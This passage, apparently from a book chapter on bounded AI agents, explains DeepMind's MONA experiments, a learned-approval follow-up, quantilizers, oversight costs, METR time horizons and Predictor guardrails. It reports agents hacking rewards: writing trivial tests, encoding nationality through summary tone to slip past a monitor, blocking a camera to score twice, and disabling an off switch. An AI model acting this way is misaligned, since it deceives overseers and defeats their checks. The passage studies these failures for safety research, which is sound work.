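Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. For the charger, $r^I$ is −3 and $r^A$ is 10 if the manager judges correctly. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this objective gives the agent no incentive to control later states or rewards, but the agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's judgment of the current action. The result covers only the incentives from this training, and a network may have learned elsewhere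 to pursue long-term plans.

The team compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same reward for each step.

In the coding environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash receives a programming problem, writes ten tests for it, and then writes code to pass them. It earns reward for passing the tests and for writing correct tests, but not for how much of the problem the tests cover. When the task was to write a function that removes consecutive duplicates from a list, the ordinarily trained agent wrote tests that used an empty list, then code that always returned an empty list. Its measured reward was high, but its code did poorly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent earned less measured reward, but its code did better on the separate set.

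In the loan environment, the model first rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it based only on the rewritten text. The team built the data so that nationality predicts the right answer every time, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more critically for an English applicant, whom it should reject according to the data, than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, this agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not change. MONA reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality.

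The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The ordinarily trained agent blocks the camera so that it can push in a second box, while the MONA agent pushes in one and doesn't block the camera. The agent blocked the camera more often as the researchers lengthened the horizon. When they added errors to the overseer's approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. MONA also removed the blocking behavior from a policy that already had it when training began.

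Agents trained with MONA earned less measured reward in these environments, but the lost reward came from passing empty tests, using nationality and moving a second box, which nobody wanted the agents to do. None of the environments included a good plan that the overseer failed to recognize, so the experiments hardly measure how much MONA reduces useful capability.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate that cost with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its 37th move in the second game against the champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, so an overseer would have given it little approval, but the move later proved brilliant. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a surprising move that wins is a good move. In the depot, however, a surprising plan with a high score might be brilliant or exploit a mistake in the objective, and the manager may be unable to tell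 which.

A quantilizer's ceiling depends on what its base distribution would propose. MONA's limit is less strict because an overseer can recognize a good plan that she would never have thought of. She can also approve new kinds of work for which no records exist. Demski and Garrabrant ask where a quantilizer's trusted distribution is supposed to come from, and that question is hardest to answer for such work.

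How much an agent gives up also depends on how the overseer forms her approval. Farquhar and colleagues arrange the options from safest to least safe:

- The overseer approves an action only if it would help her finish the job herself.
- She estimates how useful the action is if the agent carries on. The main experiments used approval of this kind.
- She asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market. Traders might foresee that a biased loan summary will earn a high reward and raise its price without mentioning the bias.
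- She completes the task in an accurate simulator, or has the AI do so, and scores the result.
- She lets the agent finish in the real world and rewards it for the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning again.

The team tested a version in which approval depended on outcomes. In the loan environment, a frozen model's final decision determined the approval for the summary, and the agent again learned to convey nationality through tone. Similarly, the depot's manager would reward the trip to bay 4 if she rated charging trips by how many parcels arrived afterwards, but would reward it no more than any other charging trip if she rated them by how useful they looked beforehand.

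MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. For example, a coding agent can look up the expected test results and write code that returns them. Designers therefore have to choose steps small enough that the overseer can judge each one and no single step can do unacceptable damage. Smaller steps require more judgments, so greater safety takes more of the overseer's time.

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought those systems posed limited risks. They gave this advice before the attack on Hugging Face.

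### A follow-up with learned approval

The camera experiment used ideal approval, which the researchers computed from a policy that behaved as intended. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) instead trained two classifiers. One predicts whether an action belongs to the intended behavior, the other predicts whether it belongs to the hack, and the approval is the difference between their predictions.

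| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The top two rows come from data that Google DeepMind released with its code, so they aren't an independent replication. The bottom row comes from Heath's own pilot, where the agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Heath attributes the agent's failures to too little training, so the result doesn't show that learned approval makes agents less capable. It is also weak evidence of safety, since an agent that rarely pushes one box into the hole has little chance of discovering how to score with two.

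### Whether limited optimization costs too much

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, argues that satisficers and quantilizers "would incur a significant performance cost" because they restrict planning and execution uniformly. The company therefore does not expect their benefits to justify the lost performance. The paper treats short horizons with approval separately and more favorably, because the approval can restore some of the foresight that the short horizon removes.

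The argument is sound for work that depends on rare discoveries. A quantilizer that almost never proposes a new delivery system can't replace an agent that can design one. The argument is weaker for routine work, where good plans are common. In the earlier dispatcher example, a quantilizer with $q$ of 10 percent averaged only 2.5 parcels fewer than the best plans. That loss could be acceptable if the manager doesn't fully trust her objective.

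The size of the capability loss also depends on the score used to measure it. MONA's coding agent had a lower measured reward than the ordinary agent but wrote better code. The Goldilocks theorem shows that limited optimization can make a faulty proxy useful. If an agent stopped faking deliveries, a comparison that uses only the proxy score would count the change as a loss of performance.

Designers also don't have to restrict every decision equally. Suppose the depot's agent makes 1,000 decisions a day, and only 20 could do serious damage. If engineers quantilize those 20 and let the planner optimize the rest, they avoid most of the performance loss. But they have to identify the 20 in advance, and the trip to bay 4 would probably be among the 980 that look routine. A uniform limit reduces performance more, partly because it doesn't require anyone to know which decisions are dangerous.

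Google DeepMind's paper does not measure how much capability bounds take away. It acknowledges that researchers have not tested most of these methods in frontier AI systems, except for short-horizon training with approval. Its judgment is a reasonable forecast about agents that have to invent things, but it doesn't rule out strict limits for agents doing ordinary jobs.

### Splitting long projects into bounded tasks

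People could also do the long-term planning themselves and give the agent one well-defined task at a time, each with fixed resources. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues, citing Eric Drexler's 2019 work, that this would sacrifice little of value. Finding cures for diseases and dealing with climate change require a lot of expertise, but rarely full autonomy. Self-driving cars combine human control with automation, since the passenger chooses the destination and can stop the car at any time, while the car does all the driving.

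The charger example shows how splitting helps. A planner with a five-step horizon won't install the charger on its own, because the payoff comes at step 8. It will if the manager makes "install the charger" today's task and gives points for finishing, so only the manager has to account for the later payoff. V-JEPA 2 worked in much the same way when people supplied photographs of the intermediate stages.

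If nobody at the depot knows that the charger is worth installing, splitting the project into tasks doesn't recover the 7 points. The short horizon then matters less than the limited knowledge of the people who write the tasks. The manager could ask another AI system to divide up the project, but that system would need a long horizon, and the tasks it writes could include a charging trip to bay 4. She would be relying on her ability to judge the proposed tasks, as the overseer does in MONA.

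The argument is therefore strongest for projects whose stages experts already understand, such as testing a list of candidate drugs. It is weaker when one stage determines what the next should be, because people have to stop and replan after each result.

### What checks cost, and what bounded agents compete with

Requests for approval also add to people's workload. Google DeepMind suggests using oversight selectively, with quick filters that pass obviously harmless actions and send doubtful ones to a slower check. If the depot's agent takes 10,000 small actions a day and a careful check takes one minute, checking them all takes about 167 hours. If a filter passes 98 percent of them, the careful checks take a little over 3 hours. To save this time without reducing safety, the filter has to catch nearly every dangerous action.

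Whether a check is worth its time depends on what the agent can do without it. The best-known measurements of this come from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) explains that METR's method uses 228 software tasks and estimates how long a professional engineer needs for each. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in engineer time, that it completes on its own half the time.

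According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), the best measured time horizons exceeded ten hours by 2026. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the tests no longer clearly measure the progress of the strongest agents. The horizons are several times shorter at an 80 percent success rate.

METR (2026) estimates that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Its estimate was every 165 days until it revised its tasks and testing software, which lowered the estimated horizons of some older models and raised those of some recent ones. If the newer trend continued, a ten-hour horizon would grow to 40 hours, a working week, in about nine months.

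*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that a time horizon measures how long a person would need for a task, not how long an agent can work unattended. A time horizon also doesn't measure how far ahead an agent plans, since an agent can complete a ten-hour task by planning only slightly ahead at each step. The time-horizon figures therefore don't show that long tasks require long-term objectives.

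Software is also unusually convenient for AI agents. Engineers can copy a programming environment, reset it, run many attempts in parallel and check the results with tests, whereas the depot can't rerun an afternoon in town. The measurements also show little about jobs that have no end, such as keeping two levels near their targets. The small language models in *BioBlue* sometimes failed at that task.

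Frequent checks can save time when an agent completes a task only half the time. Suppose a ten-hour task has ten equal parts, and the agent has a 50 percent chance of completing all of them. If failures are independent, it completes each part with probability $0.5^{1/10}$, or about 0.933. Suppose also that each check takes a person 10 minutes and catches every failure. If a check finds a failure, the agent repeats all the work that check covered.

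| Chance of completing the whole task unaided | One check at the end | A check after each part |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20.3 hours | 12.5 hours |
| 99% | 10.3 hours | 11.7 hours |

For the less reliable agent, checking each part saves nearly 8 hours on average, because a failure wastes one hour of work instead of ten. For the more reliable one, checking adds about 1.4 hours. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* makes the same point about user approval, which current agents often need simply because they make mistakes. As agents improve, users will have less reason to accept the interruptions unless they are concerned about safety.

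### Competition for long-term planners

Competition can create pressure to remove bounds that reduce capability. Suppose two depots serve the same town, one with a planner that looks five steps ahead and the other with a planner that looks twenty. The second depot gains 7 points from every investment like the charger and can use them to lower its prices. The first then loses customers unless it lengthens its planner's horizon or finds the investments some other way. Branwen argued that agents would outcompete tools because waiting for human approval slows tools down, and the argument applies equally to a short horizon.

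The pressure would be weaker if depots that use long-term planners also bore the harm those planners cause. A customer who gets her parcel sooner may never learn that the agent disabled its off switch. If the agent blocks driveways or reserves every public charger, it mostly harms other people. A depot that keeps its planner bounded loses sales, while much of the benefit goes to the rest of the town. A rule requiring both depots to bound their planners would remove this disadvantage between them, but a depot in a country without the rule would still have an advantage.

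Competition favors long horizons only in some settings. Where managers already know which investments pay off, they can assign them as bounded tasks and get most of the gain. Buyers may also prefer an agent whose work they can check at each stage, especially while it still fails often. The pressure for long horizons is greatest where the payoff comes late and only the AI system can work out how to reach it, which is also where people are least able to judge its plans.

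### Accuracy and the trade-off

LawZero's claim that accuracy and safety support each other is plausible for the Predictor, because a Predictor closer to the Bayesian posterior gives better forecasts and also makes fewer mistakes about harm when it serves as a guardrail. An agent still faces a trade-off between safety and capability, because it also has to choose actions, and the safest action often isn't the most useful one.

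Suppose the manager will accept at most a 0.1 percent risk of serious harm per day, and the depot has three plans:

| Plan | Parcels delivered | True risk of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.2% |
| B | 90 | 0.05% |
| C | 70 | 0.01% |

If the Predictor may underestimate risks by a factor of four, engineers have to block every plan with an estimated risk above 0.025 percent. Only plan C then passes, even if the estimates for these three plans happen to be correct. If engineers know that the Predictor is exact, they can raise the limit to 0.1 percent, and the agent can use plan B. This recovers 20 of the 30 parcels lost to the guardrail, but not the other 10, because plan A is too dangerous.

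Consequence invariance also limits capability, because engineers are not allowed to choose the version of the Predictor that leads to the most deliveries. This rules out the most direct way of tuning the model to the depot's work.

A more accurate model also helps the planner find plans that people don't want, such as the trip to bay 4. A guardrail that uses the same model and counts the loss of the switch as harm can block that trip. Blocking it lowers the chance of success from 95 to 60 percent, however accurate the model is.
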